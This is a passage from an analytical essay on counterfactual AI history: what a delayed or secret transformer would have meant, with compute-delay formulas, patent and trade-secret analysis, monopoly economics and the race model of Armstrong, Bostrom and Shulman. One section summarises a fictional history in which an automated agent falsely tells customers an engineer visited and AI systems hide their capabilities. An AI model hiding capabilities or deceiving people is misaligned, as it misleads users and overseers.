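The figure for the transformer has a similar weakness. Teams that adopted it early may also have been better at training models, so some of the gain attributed to the design may be due to their skill. The conversion from loss to compute is also sensitive to the exponent used. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, a 4.6% lower loss would be equivalent to only about 2.6 times as much compute, not 7.2.

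Experiments avoid the problem of hidden skill because the same team trains every model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han trained models using one published recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because losses on different text collections aren't comparable. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes over the same period reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

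The oldest recipe in the experiment was GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the experiment can't measure what the transformer added. It does suggest how quickly later improvements could have made up for a missing transformer. Better recipes alone improved efficiency by a factor of 1.24 a year, and at that rate a sevenfold gain takes nine years. Recipes and text together improved it by a factor of 1.57 a year, which would shorten the time to a little over four years. Both estimates are much longer than "nearly two" years.

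Patel and Han think their result understates the value of work on models. Much of that work stopped large training runs from breaking down, which doesn't show up as a saving in small ones. Better text may help small models more than large ones, because a small model has less room for useless material. Their rates therefore can't be safely applied to the largest models, but these reservations don't show that the faster estimate is right. Ho has since become more cautious. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the measured progress might come from better data.

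Even with perfect data, "years of algorithmic progress" would be an unreliable unit. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate depends on the baseline. Suppose developers keep training larger versions of one modern transformer and invent nothing new. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap widens with compute, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the progress between 2012 and 2023, which would make it worth nearly eight average years.

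### From a gain to a delay

A more useful question is how long developers would have needed to buy the missing performance with extra compute. If training compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, it grows by $g^t$ in $t$ years. A field that lacks a method with a gain of $G$ catches up to where it would have been when $g^t = G$, so the delay is

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

The training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, a sevenfold gain takes ln 7 / ln 4.1, or 1.4 years. The table also gives the delay for slower growth. The last column assumes flat spending and a 32-fold improvement in chips over ten years, a common version of Moore's law, so compute grows by a factor of 1.41 a year.

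| Gain from the transformer | Delay if compute grows 4.1 times a year | 2 times a year | 1.41 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (published models) | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 77 (training experiments, 2017 compute) | 3.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 352 (extrapolation to 2023 compute) | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 16.9 years |

The estimates of the gain differ by a factor of fifty, but the delays in the first column differ only by a factor of three, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the gain. Even a very uncertain gain therefore gives a fairly narrow range of delays, provided the growth of compute is known. Slowing that growth from 4.1 to 2 doubles every delay.

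The calculation assumes that extra compute is the only way to catch up. If other methods had also kept improving, the delay would have been shorter. Removing the transformer's contribution from the 22,000-fold gain leaves an improvement of about 2.4 times a year from everything else. Combined with growing compute, that makes a factor of ten a year, so missing a 7-fold gain would cause a delay of only ten months. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, other methods improved by 1.2 times a year, so the delay from missing a 352-fold gain falls only from 4.2 to 3.6 years.

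### Why the conversion is not a forecast

The factor of 4.1 comes from a world that had transformers. If chips contributed a factor of 1.41, the remaining factor of 2.9 came mostly from developers spending more. They spent more partly because transformers kept improving predictably as they got larger, and because customers and investors eventually paid for the results.

An LSTM would have improved less than a transformer from the same increase in spending. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, ten times the compute cuts a transformer's excess loss by 19% and an LSTM's by 14%. Fewer people would have paid for the next tenfold increase, so compute would have grown more slowly and the delay would have been longer, towards the right of the table. The 2021 prediction that "nothing" would have happened without transformers amounts to assuming a growth factor close to 1, and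 the delay given by the formula grows without limit as the factor approaches 1.

This effect could have been weaker than it sounds. Developers might have spent more to make up for a poorer method, at least while they were competing. They would also have had a strong reason to look for something better than the LSTM, and any design that closed part of the gap would have reduced $G$. It isn't obvious how these effects would have balanced, but I would not treat 4.1 as a neutral assumption.

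Better methods can also depend on compute to be worth anything. Sanderson and colleagues class the transformer as an advance of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the idea by comparing two simple equations. In the usual one, capability is the quality of the methods multiplied by training compute:

$$\text{capability} = A \times T$$

In the extreme alternative, methods help only up to the level of the available compute:

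$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose $T$ is 100. Raising $A$ from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten under both equations. Raising it again to 1,000 brings another tenfold gain under the first equation, but no gain under the second until somebody buys more compute. Nobody claims that the second equation is literally true of language models, but if they behave even partly that way, finding the transformer in a world that had stopped buying compute would have changed little at first, and its full benefit would have come only as budgets grew.

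### Compute overhang

A late transformer differs from a missing one because a compute overhang builds up before the transformer arrives. People often cite such overhangs as a reason delays in AI don't last.

Suppose nobody finds the transformer until June 2022, five years late, and budgets for language models stay at their 2017 level until then. If chips improve 32-fold in ten years, they improve by √32, about 5.7 times, in five. The larger transformer of 2017 took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, so the same money would buy about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2022.

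With compute growing 4.1 times a year, the real field would have passed that level after ln 5.7 / ln 4.1, or 1.2 years, so the overhang recovers 1.2 of the five lost years. If spending then grows as it did historically, the late field stays 3.8 years behind indefinitely. The same chips are available in both worlds in any given year, so the late field can catch up only by matching the real field's spending.

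| Yearly growth in spending after 2022 | Yearly growth in compute | Years behind in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 times (historical pace) | 4.1 times | 3.8 |
| 5 times | 7.1 times | 1.8 |
| 8.4 times | 11.9 times | 0 |

Spending could well have climbed faster. By 2022 investors might have made money from other kinds of AI, and large technology companies could have switched existing data centres to the new method. In the extreme case, developers would have kept raising their budgets for other designs, so they would have had the compute for a very large transformer as soon as somebody found it. They might then have made up most of the delay within a year or two.

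Better training text would also have helped, if people had kept collecting and filtering it. At the rate Patel and Han measured, five years of better text is worth about 7.9 times as much compute. Together with cheaper chips, that gives the late field a starting advantage of 44 times over 2017. The real field was improving its text too, so this advantage should be compared with combined growth of 6.2 times a year, and the overhang recovers about 2.1 years instead of 1.2. This estimate is probably generous, since people did much of the work on text to train transformers.

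Several things would have slowed developers as they caught up. Christiano argued in 2021 that developers couldn't safely make an LSTM training run thousands of times larger in one step, and the same applies to a newly discovered transformer. Factories and power stations also take years to build. The chips might have been less suitable too, because without demand from language models, chipmakers would have had less reason to specialise in large matrix multiplications.

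### An alternative history in which scaling comes late

David Manheim, who studies large-scale risks, has written a fictional history in which AI develops quietly and then very fast. He was responding to people who blame early worries about AI for speeding up its development, by inspiring the founders of leading companies. His story supposes that nobody had such worries. It depends on the following assumptions:

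- Nobody takes human-level AI seriously outside science fiction, so DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist.
- The image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 still happens, but the investment that followed it comes years later.
- The transformer still appears, out of work on translation, and spreads because it trains efficiently in parallel.
- For years nobody tries to make language models much larger.
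- Big technology companies pay for AI from their own funds and say little about it, so no public race begins.
- Other demand keeps chips improving, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, licenses its technology to other firms.
- Somebody eventually notices that scaling works.

In the story, cloud companies sell language models as dull office software, and the public hardly notices them until 2025. Hobbyists are the first to see that much larger models are much better, and the big companies quietly copy them. By early 2027 those companies are spending billions of dollars on models and running them on 2027 chips rather than 2024 ones, so a much steeper rise follows the slow start.

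Safety gets little attention. Developers avoid training models on human preferences because it is expensive, and they leave customers to handle harmful outputs. When an automated agent tells telephone customers that an engineer has already visited, the company apologises and buys monitoring software. By the time anyone asks what happens if the systems become more generally capable, they already run much of the economy. Nobody notices that some are hiding what they can do.

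Manheim says that "none of this is evidence", but the story is still useful for checking which assumptions produce the steep finish. In it, a model as large as GPT-4 comes to cost a few million dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more. If that means a twentyfold fall in cost, chips improving 32-fold a decade would take almost nine years to deliver it, but in the story it happens only about four years after GPT-4's real release in 2023. Chips would cut the cost fourfold in that time, so the other factor of five has to come from better methods or from the extra chip supply that follows ASML's licensing, which is a convenient invention.

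Manheim's story also both delays scaling and removes the people who worried about safety, though either could happen without the other. A late transformer would only have delayed scaling. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, both before the transformer paper, and many of the people who later studied the dangers of AI were also working by then. Their absence accounts for most of the neglect in the story. Manheim may be right that a world without them would have been less careful, but that is little evidence of what the same people would have done with a few more years.

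### Would the extra time have been useful?

The simplest argument for delay is that some preparation doesn't depend on having powerful systems. Governments can train specialists, universities can build research groups, and philosophers and engineers can work out what it would mean for a system to be under control. In June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train systems from human judgements, which they tested on video games and simulated robots. Developers later used that approach to make chatbots follow instructions. With five more years before large language models, researchers might have had other methods ready when developers needed them.

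The overhang calculation strengthens this argument, since most of the delay would have remained available for preparation unless spending jumped.

A late transformer would also have delayed safety research, because people learn a great deal about safety by studying the systems themselves. Before 2017, nobody could study how a large language model misleads its users or responds to attempts to restrain it. Safety depends partly on when dangerous systems arrive and partly on how long researchers have to study systems that are advanced enough to learn from but not yet dangerous.

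Fast catching up would shorten that second period. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous systems need a thousand times as much compute as the first instructive ones. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, researchers have 4.9 years between the two. If a late field is catching up and its compute grows by a factor of 11.9 a year, they have 2.8. The delay would then leave researchers with five more years before relevant systems exist, but about two fewer years with those systems before dangerous ones arrive.

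Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much people can learn in advance. It is if the main obstacles are slow institutions and a shortage of trained researchers, since both can improve without any particular model to study, but not if useful safety research consists mostly of experiments on the latest systems. The case for delay is much stronger if spending grows no faster after the discovery than it did historically, because researchers then gain the extra years and still have the full 4.9 years with instructive systems.

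## Whether one company could have kept the transformer to itself

If Google had kept the transformer to itself, only its rivals would have had to do without it, whereas every developer would have if nobody had found it until 2022. In that case, the frontier of AI might have advanced almost as fast as it really did, or much more slowly, depending on how long Google stayed the only owner and what it did with the transformer.

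A company can stop others from using an invention by patenting it or keeping it secret. A patent lets the company sue anyone who uses the invention without permission, but the company must describe the invention publicly. Secrecy gives no protection against people who work it out for themselves. Google applied for patents on the transformer and then published the method.

### What the patents cover

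Google filed its first patent application on the transformer on 23 May 2017, twenty days before *Attention Is All You Need* appeared. The application led to a family of US patents, starting with number 10,452,978 in October 2019. A later patent in the family, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), lists the eight people who wrote the paper as its inventors.

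A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from doing. Someone infringes a claim only by using every element in it, so a claim with fewer elements covers more. The broadest claim in the 2020 patent describes a decoder that writes its output one position at a time. In each layer, the decoder derives queries, keys and values from the positions written so far and uses them to update each position's vector. This claim doesn't include softmax, and the position code, the feed-forward layers and the attention to an encoder appear only in narrower claims.

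Read literally, this claim could also cover linear attention, which uses queries, keys and values too. Google might then have blocked some of the recurrent designs that rivals would have turned to, though not an ordinary LSTM or a convolutional network. But a claim that broad is easier to attack, because a patent is invalid if earlier work contained the same invention or made it obvious. The examiner considered *End-To-End Memory Networks* and Lin and colleagues' self-attention before granting the patent. A rival's lawyers could also have cited Schmidhuber's fast weight networks.

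One reply in an online discussion, *Is the current legal situation with patents different?*, argues that Google's patent covers only designs with both an encoder and a decoder, and so does not cover OpenAI's GPT-2, which has only a decoder. This is doubtful because the broadest claim of the 2020 patent includes no encoder, although it requires the decoder to receive a representation of everything in the input. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's prompt fits that description.

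Google also applied for separate patents on models without an encoder. *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) dates back to a filing on 27 October 2017, more than seven months before OpenAI published GPT-1. In the application, Google claimed a method that joins the input and the output so far into one sequence and uses masked self-attention to choose the next token, as GPT models do. The patent office may have narrowed these claims before granting any patents. Trea's *Ryan Sepassi*, a list of one inventor's patents, dates the first two grants under this title to January 2023 and January 2024, and Patent Leaderboard's *Ben Goodrich* lists three more in 2025.

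### Why patents would have been a weak barrier

The dates show how little a patent could have done in the early years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2017 | Google applies for its first transformer patent |
| June 2017 | Google publishes the transformer paper |
| October 2017 | Google applies for a patent on decoder-only models |
| June 2018 | OpenAI publishes GPT-1 |
| November 2018 | The first application becomes public |
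| October 2019 | Google receives its first US transformer patent |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public |
| January 2023 | Google receives its first decoder-only patent |

An owner can't sue until the patent office grants the patent. Google therefore had no transformer patent to enforce until October 2019, after GPT-1 and GPT-2. It had no patent aimed specifically at decoder-only models until seven weeks after ChatGPT came out.

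Applying for a patent also ends secrecy. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, and according to the Canadian record of the invention, Google (2023), the application became public on 29 November 2018. If Google had filed for patents but published no paper, its rivals could have read the method about 17 months later than they did. A company that wants protection only in the United States can ask the patent office not to publish the application until it grants the patent. That would have extended the delay to about 28 months but left developers in every other country free to use the method.

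Winning a lawsuit might not have kept rivals out either. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), American courts don't automatically order a patent infringer to stop, and may award money instead. A rival with rich backers could have paid Google a royalty and kept using the transformer, so Google would have earned money from the invention without having it to itself.

Google seems not to have tried to keep the transformer to itself. Stanford Law School's *Google LLC*, a page in a database of patent lawsuits, lists one case in which Google accused another company of infringement (the speaker maker Sonos, in 2022) and 81 in which others accused Google. The page covers only one of the company's legal names, doesn't give the patents at issue, and wouldn't include private licences. It is still fairly good evidence that Google hasn't used its transformer patents to shut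 anyone out, because a lawsuit against OpenAI over them would have been major news.

A company that faces so many lawsuits has good reason to hold patents it never asserts, since it can threaten to sue back. Google's general counsel wrote of a "decadelong emphasis on patenting our AI developments" in a letter quoted in ABA Journal's *Proposed patent reforms will harm AI innovation, Google GC says*. OpenAI has promised to use its own patents only defensively, although Law360's *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'* notes that the wording seems to allow lawsuits against anyone who sues first. In Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024), the patent lawyer Dina Blikshteyn calls stockpiling patents for defense a well-established strategy. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI since 2019, also has a very large stock of patents with which to retaliate.

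Google also gave away some of its rights by releasing the transformer code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use the contributors' patents to the extent that the code needs them. A rival that wrote its own version couldn't rely on that licence as easily. But a company that wanted to exclude others would be unlikely to have released working code on those terms.

### The people who knew

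Secrecy would have avoided the publication problem, but it depends on people, and people change jobs.

| Author | Left Google | Next organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Early 2017 | NEAR |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Cohere |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | OpenAI |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021 | Character.AI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Inceptive |
| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Adept |
| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Adept |
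| Llion Jones | 2023 | Sakana AI |

Polosukhin had already left the company when the paper came out. If each of the eight researchers had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the probability that at least one would leave within two years is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If thirty people knew the method well, which is more realistic for a company that uses it in products, the probability is 99.8%.

The rate at which researchers actually left Google overstates how fast the secret would have spread, because some of them left to build companies on a method that everyone could use. If Google alone had owned the transformer, they might have stayed to keep working on it. But anyone who did leave would have taken far more valuable knowledge with them.

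The law gives an employer only partial protection. California, where Google is based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law does forbid them to take confidential information with them. In 2017 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, sued Uber over about 14,000 files that an engineer had downloaded before he left, and Uber settled the following year for shares worth about $245 million. Proving that a former employee used an idea he remembered is much harder. The transformer's main idea, to drop recurrence and let the words attend to each other, fits in one sentence, and a former employee could steer a new team towards it without saying it.

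The idea could be stated in a sentence, but making it work also depended on the skill of particular people. Google's early versions only matched the LSTM until Shazeer rewrote the code. He returned to Google in August 2024 under a deal with Character.AI that eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) values at $2.7 billion. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) puts it at more than $2 billion, for Shazeer and part of his team. Anybody could read the transformer paper for free by then, so Google was paying for experience that no paper contains. It was also paying for a licence to Character.AI's technology, so it's impossible to say how much of the money was for Shazeer alone.

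Even at that price, Google kept Shazeer for less than two years. In June 2026, when he was co-leading its Gemini models, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* says many people credited him with helping Gemini close the gap on ChatGPT. If Google couldn't keep one of its most valued engineers by paying that much, it could hardly have relied on keeping all eight authors in 2017, when few people knew what they were worth.

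### Why researchers wanted to publish

A secretive company also has trouble hiring. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and in 2016 Apple, long known for secrecy, began to let its AI researchers publish, partly to attract them. Ben Cottier, who studied how language models spread between developers, concludes in *Publication decisions for large language models* that researchers at leading companies still had a strong incentive in 2022 to publish details of training and design.

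Google eventually restricted publication of its AI research. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then the company's head of AI, had told staff in February to share papers only after the work had become a product. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Both changes came after ChatGPT had shown how valuable the research was.

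In June 2017 the transformer was a good translation system, and nobody had trained a large language model with it. To keep it secret, managers would have had to recognise its importance years before anyone could have demonstrated it, or else keep everything secret and accept that recruiting would be harder. They were therefore unlikely to single out the transformer for secrecy. A company that habitually kept its research secret is easier to imagine, but it might not have employed the eight people who developed the transformer.

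Google would also have had to suppress the papers that followed. In January 2018 another Google team, including Shazeer and Kaiser, published a transformer without an encoder and used it to write Wikipedia-style articles. OpenAI's GPT-1 paper cites that work as the source of the model's design.

### How fast rivals caught up with GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 is a historical measure of how long a lead lasts when rivals know how a system works but can't get a copy. OpenAI described the model's design, size and data in a paper but kept the weights (the trained parameters) to itself. Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models, and Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises his findings.

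| Event | Time after GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|
| DeepMind produces a better model, Gopher | 7 months |
| Meta releases an equally good model, OPT-175B, for others to download | 23 months |

DeepMind didn't describe Gopher publicly until December 2021, a year after producing it, so outsiders judging by published models would have thought GPT-3's lead lasted much longer than it did. Cottier thinks such delays probably slowed the spread of similar models considerably.

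*Drivers of large language model diffusion* finds that until May 2022, developers mostly obtained models like GPT-3 through incremental research, building their own from shared knowledge without trying to copy GPT-3 exactly. After that, replication and open publication became the main routes. This suggests that keeping one model secret gives little protection when competitors already understand the general method.

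Money was a bigger obstacle. *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022) found that only well-funded companies, or collaborations that included companies, had developed models like GPT-3, even though the cost of replicating it had fallen a lot in two years.

Training the larger version of the 2017 transformer took 672 GPU-hours, which a university group could afford, so the cost would not have kept rivals out. Once a rival had the idea, it could have tested it within a week. One company could therefore have kept the transformer to itself only by keeping the idea from spreading.

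A seven-month lag therefore doesn't apply directly to a secret transformer. Rivals would have lacked the description that helped them match GPT-3, but they would have needed far less money. Facebook's nearly complete system and Google's staff turnover suggest a short monopoly, while the disappointing results from Google's early versions suggest a longer one. One to three years seems a reasonable guess, somewhat shorter than the lags in the GCHQ case.

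The transformer would have been least valuable as a secret in its first years. In 2018 an LSTM with attention could still match it at translation, and nobody trained a model as large as GPT-3 until 2020. A monopoly that ended in 2019 would have deprived rivals of some experience and a few good papers, but the most expensive competition would not yet have begun. Google would have had to keep the method secret through the years when most of its inventors left the company to gain a lasting lead.

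### Would a sole owner have used it?

If Google had kept the transformer secret, further progress at the frontier would have depended on how hard the company pushed the method. Economists have a standard reason to expect a dominant company to push less hard than a newcomer.

The argument goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose Google earns 100 from search and would earn 120 in total if it also sold a chatbot. The chatbot would add only 20, because it would replace some searches that already earn Google money. A newcomer with no search business to lose would gain all 60 that it earned from a chatbot. Economists call this the replacement effect. If the chatbot costs 25 to develop, only the newcomer would build it.

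Once a newcomer had launched a chatbot, Google would have more reason to launch one too. Suppose Google would then earn 50 if it did nothing and 80 if it launched.

| Situation | Google's earnings without a chatbot | With a chatbot | Gain | Gain after development cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Google can build one | 100 | 120 | 20 | −5 |
| A rival has launched one | 50 | 80 | 30 | 5 |

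Google ends up poorer than before the rival arrived, but it now has a reason to act. The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the result, but they illustrate why a company certain of its monopoly may leave an invention unused.

An incumbent with little incentive to use an invention may still have a strong incentive to own it. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that an incumbent can be willing to pay more for an invention than a newcomer would, because it has an existing monopoly to protect. In the example, Google earns at least 100 with exclusive ownership and 50 without it, so exclusive ownership is worth at least 50 to Google even if it never launches anything.

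The replacement effect applies only where the new product competes with the old. A transformer that improves search makes search more profitable, and Google began using one, BERT, to interpret search queries in 2019. A sole owner would probably have used transformers widely in translation, search and advertising while neglecting chatbots. Google had chatbots that it chose not to release, and Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* describes how it came to see ChatGPT as a potential threat to its dominance in search. That fits Arrow's argument, although worries about errors and reputation could also explain why Google held its chatbots back.

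The distinction matters for the frontier because chatbots later gave companies a reason to spend much more on training. A model that interprets search queries has to be small and fast, because it must handle billions of them cheaply. If Google had seen no business in larger models, it would have had less reason to try making a language model a thousand times larger.

### Do monopolies invent more?

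The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued the opposite in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought large companies with secure profits were better placed to pay for research, which is expensive and often fails, and that the hope of a temporary monopoly made the risk worthwhile. Google fits the argument about profits quite well, because its advertising income paid for the eight researchers, colleagues with time to join them, and chips to test many variants on. It fits the argument about monopoly badly, since it gave the result away within weeks of filing for a patent.

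Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues tried to reconcile these views in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). They used data on about 300 British listed companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by profit margins, with thin margins meaning strong competition, and innovation by the number of patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition.

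Their explanation depends on how evenly matched the companies in an industry are. When two companies are level, each earns little, and either can escape the competition by inventing something, so tougher competition makes both try harder. A company far behind can at best catch up, and tougher competition reduces what it would earn by doing so, so it may give up. Most industries stay level when competition is weak, but their companies are under little pressure to invent. When competition is very strong, many industries end up with one company ahead and the others discouraged from trying to catch up.

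If this applies to AI, a secret transformer would have hurt innovation by making Google complacent and discouraging its rivals. But the evidence is thin. Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American companies in 2013 and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation instead of an inverted U. Profit margins and patents are also poor measures of competition and innovation in a field where the most important developers lose money and publish their best ideas.

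Bell, the American telephone monopoly, is closer to the case of a single company with a great laboratory. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947. In 1956 the company settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents without charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares later inventions that built on Bell's patents with similar ones that didn't. It finds that opening the patents led to a lasting increase in innovation in other industries but had no measurable effect in telephone equipment, where Bell could still keep competitors out of the market.

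Bell's history supports both sides. A monopoly produced the transistor, and other people found more uses for Bell's inventions once they were free to use them. The transformer's early history looks similar. Google invented it, and OpenAI, with a fraction of Google's money, first trained it as a general-purpose text generator and kept making it larger.

An exclusive owner might eventually have found the same uses for the transformer, but with fewer people trying. If one team has a 10% chance of finding an important new use in a given year, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent teams will find one. The advantage is smaller if all ten teams pursue the same fashionable idea. The calculation also leaves out whether a team could get managers to pay for developing what it found. A team inside Google would have had to persuade one set of managers, while outside Google any of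 several could have agreed.

Frontier AI would probably have advanced more slowly if one company had kept the transformer to itself, mainly because others would not have found new uses for it. The loss in basic research looks smaller, since Google had the people and money for such research with or without competitors.

### OpenAI as a counterweight

Fear of a single dominant developer shaped the field before the transformer existed. Google bought DeepMind, the best-known AI laboratory of the time, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop advanced AI, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. That December they founded OpenAI with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. The email later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

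OpenAI's founders soon had to decide who would control it. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), Musk pledged $1 billion to the organization, which began as a nonprofit. OpenAI says that in 2017 and 2018 he demanded that he be given control or that Tesla, his car company, absorb it, and that he left when the other founders refused. Musk says he gave $38 million to a charity whose leaders then turned it into a business without telling him.

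The emails from before the dispute are better evidence than the legal papers, which each side wrote to win its case. Musk, Sutskever and Brockman had helped found OpenAI in December 2015 to prevent one company from dominating AI. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, might create a dictatorship through AI, and that it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk the power to do the same.

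The lawsuit hasn't settled who was right. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors took only two hours, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jurors answered questions about the deadline and did not rule on the allegations. Musk said he would appeal, though The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult.

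OpenAI was founded eighteen months before the transformer paper, with money, strong researchers and the explicit aim of not leaving AI to Google. In April 2017 its staff published a large LSTM that had learned to tell positive product reviews from negative ones just by predicting the next character. They were already studying what language models could learn as they got larger, so they would probably have continued with whatever network they had. A visibly dominant company tends to provoke rivals like this. A company that hid its advantage might have gone longer without such rivals, but only by not using that advantage in public.

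### Openness and the race for safety

Keeping rivals out could also give a developer a long enough lead to slow down and make its system safe without losing first place. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies risks from advanced AI, discusses this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expects openness to do mostly good in the short run, because more people can use and improve each discovery. Closer to very powerful AI, he argues, open science and code could shrink the leader's advantage until it can't take any precaution that causes a delay without falling behind. He sees fewer drawbacks to openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals.

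In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk, a fellow founder of OpenAI, that it would make sense for the organisation to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's size or design, citing competition and safety.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the worry about haste into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). It makes the following assumptions:

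- Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only one can win.
- Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum $\mu$.
- Each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, and safety slows it down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins.
- The winner's $s$ is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number $e$, called enmity, measures how much the team minds a rival's victory.

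Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can accept defeat and expect $(1-e)s$. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$ and expect about that much. It accepts defeat as long as

$$(1-e)s \geq s - \Delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses $s = \Delta/e$, capped at 1. With maximum enmity, $e = 1$, a lead of 0.3 allows a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, and a lead of 0.6 allows 60%.

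More teams make close races likelier. The table gives the average chance of avoiding disaster when $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1.

| Number of teams | All capabilities known | No team knows any capability, even its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 20% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the teams less safe here, because a team that learns it is slightly behind can cut just enough safety to get ahead. Sharing methods would also do harm, by making the teams' capabilities more alike. If $\mu$, the spread in capabilities, falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance of a safe outcome for two teams that don't know their capabilities drops from 50% to 25%. Bostrom feared that open science would have this effect.

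The model also reproduces the reasoning behind OpenAI's founding. If $e = 0.8$ and only one team is developing AI, that team has no reason to hurry and is perfectly safe. An outsider who dislikes the team expects a payoff of 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If the outsider founds a second team, and neither team knows its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.625. The outsider then expects 0.625 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2), or 0.375. Joining the race nearly doubles the outsider's expected payoff and raises the chance of disaster from zero to 37.5%.

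The model's strong case for one developer depends largely on its assumptions. In the model, teams are careless only when they rush, so a team with no rivals is safe. Real developers also make mistakes because they are overconfident, want to save money or don't know what to look for, and competitors and outside researchers can catch some of those mistakes. If the transformer had stayed inside Google, university groups couldn't have studied how such networks work or fail.

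The assumption that only one team can win matters even more. If it holds, competition doesn't prevent concentrated power, and the founders of a rival can only hope to be the winner. If several developers can share the field, competition keeps any single company from deciding what AI is used for or who may use it, a benefit the model leaves out. The history since 2017 looks more like a shared field. DeepMind passed GPT-3 within seven months, and no developer has held the lead for long. That could change if AI systems become able to improve themselves quickly, the situation Armstrong and his co-authors had in mind.

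The model's warning has limited relevance to a secret kept in 2017. The transformer was then many years from anything that could cause the kind of disaster the model describes, so a lead of one to three years in translation would have given Google little to be careful about. Google could have used a lead to improve safety only if it still had one when the systems became dangerous.

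## What happened when finished systems were held back

Google once had a lead that gave it time to be careful. It had a working chatbot by January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, and kept it inside the company. Other developers have also finished systems and then delayed releasing them. Their cases are the best evidence on the last of the four what-if questions, in which the transformer paper appears on time but the public gets finished products later.

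| System | Existed by | When the public got it or an equivalent | Who released it | Stated reason for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | August 2019 (a copy), November 2019 (the original) | Two recent graduates, then OpenAI | People could use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text |
| Meena | January 2020 | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | OpenAI | It fell short of Google's principles on safety and fairness |
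| LaMDA | May 2021 | November 2022 (ChatGPT), March 2023 (Bard) | OpenAI, then Google | Errors, offensive answers and possible misuse |
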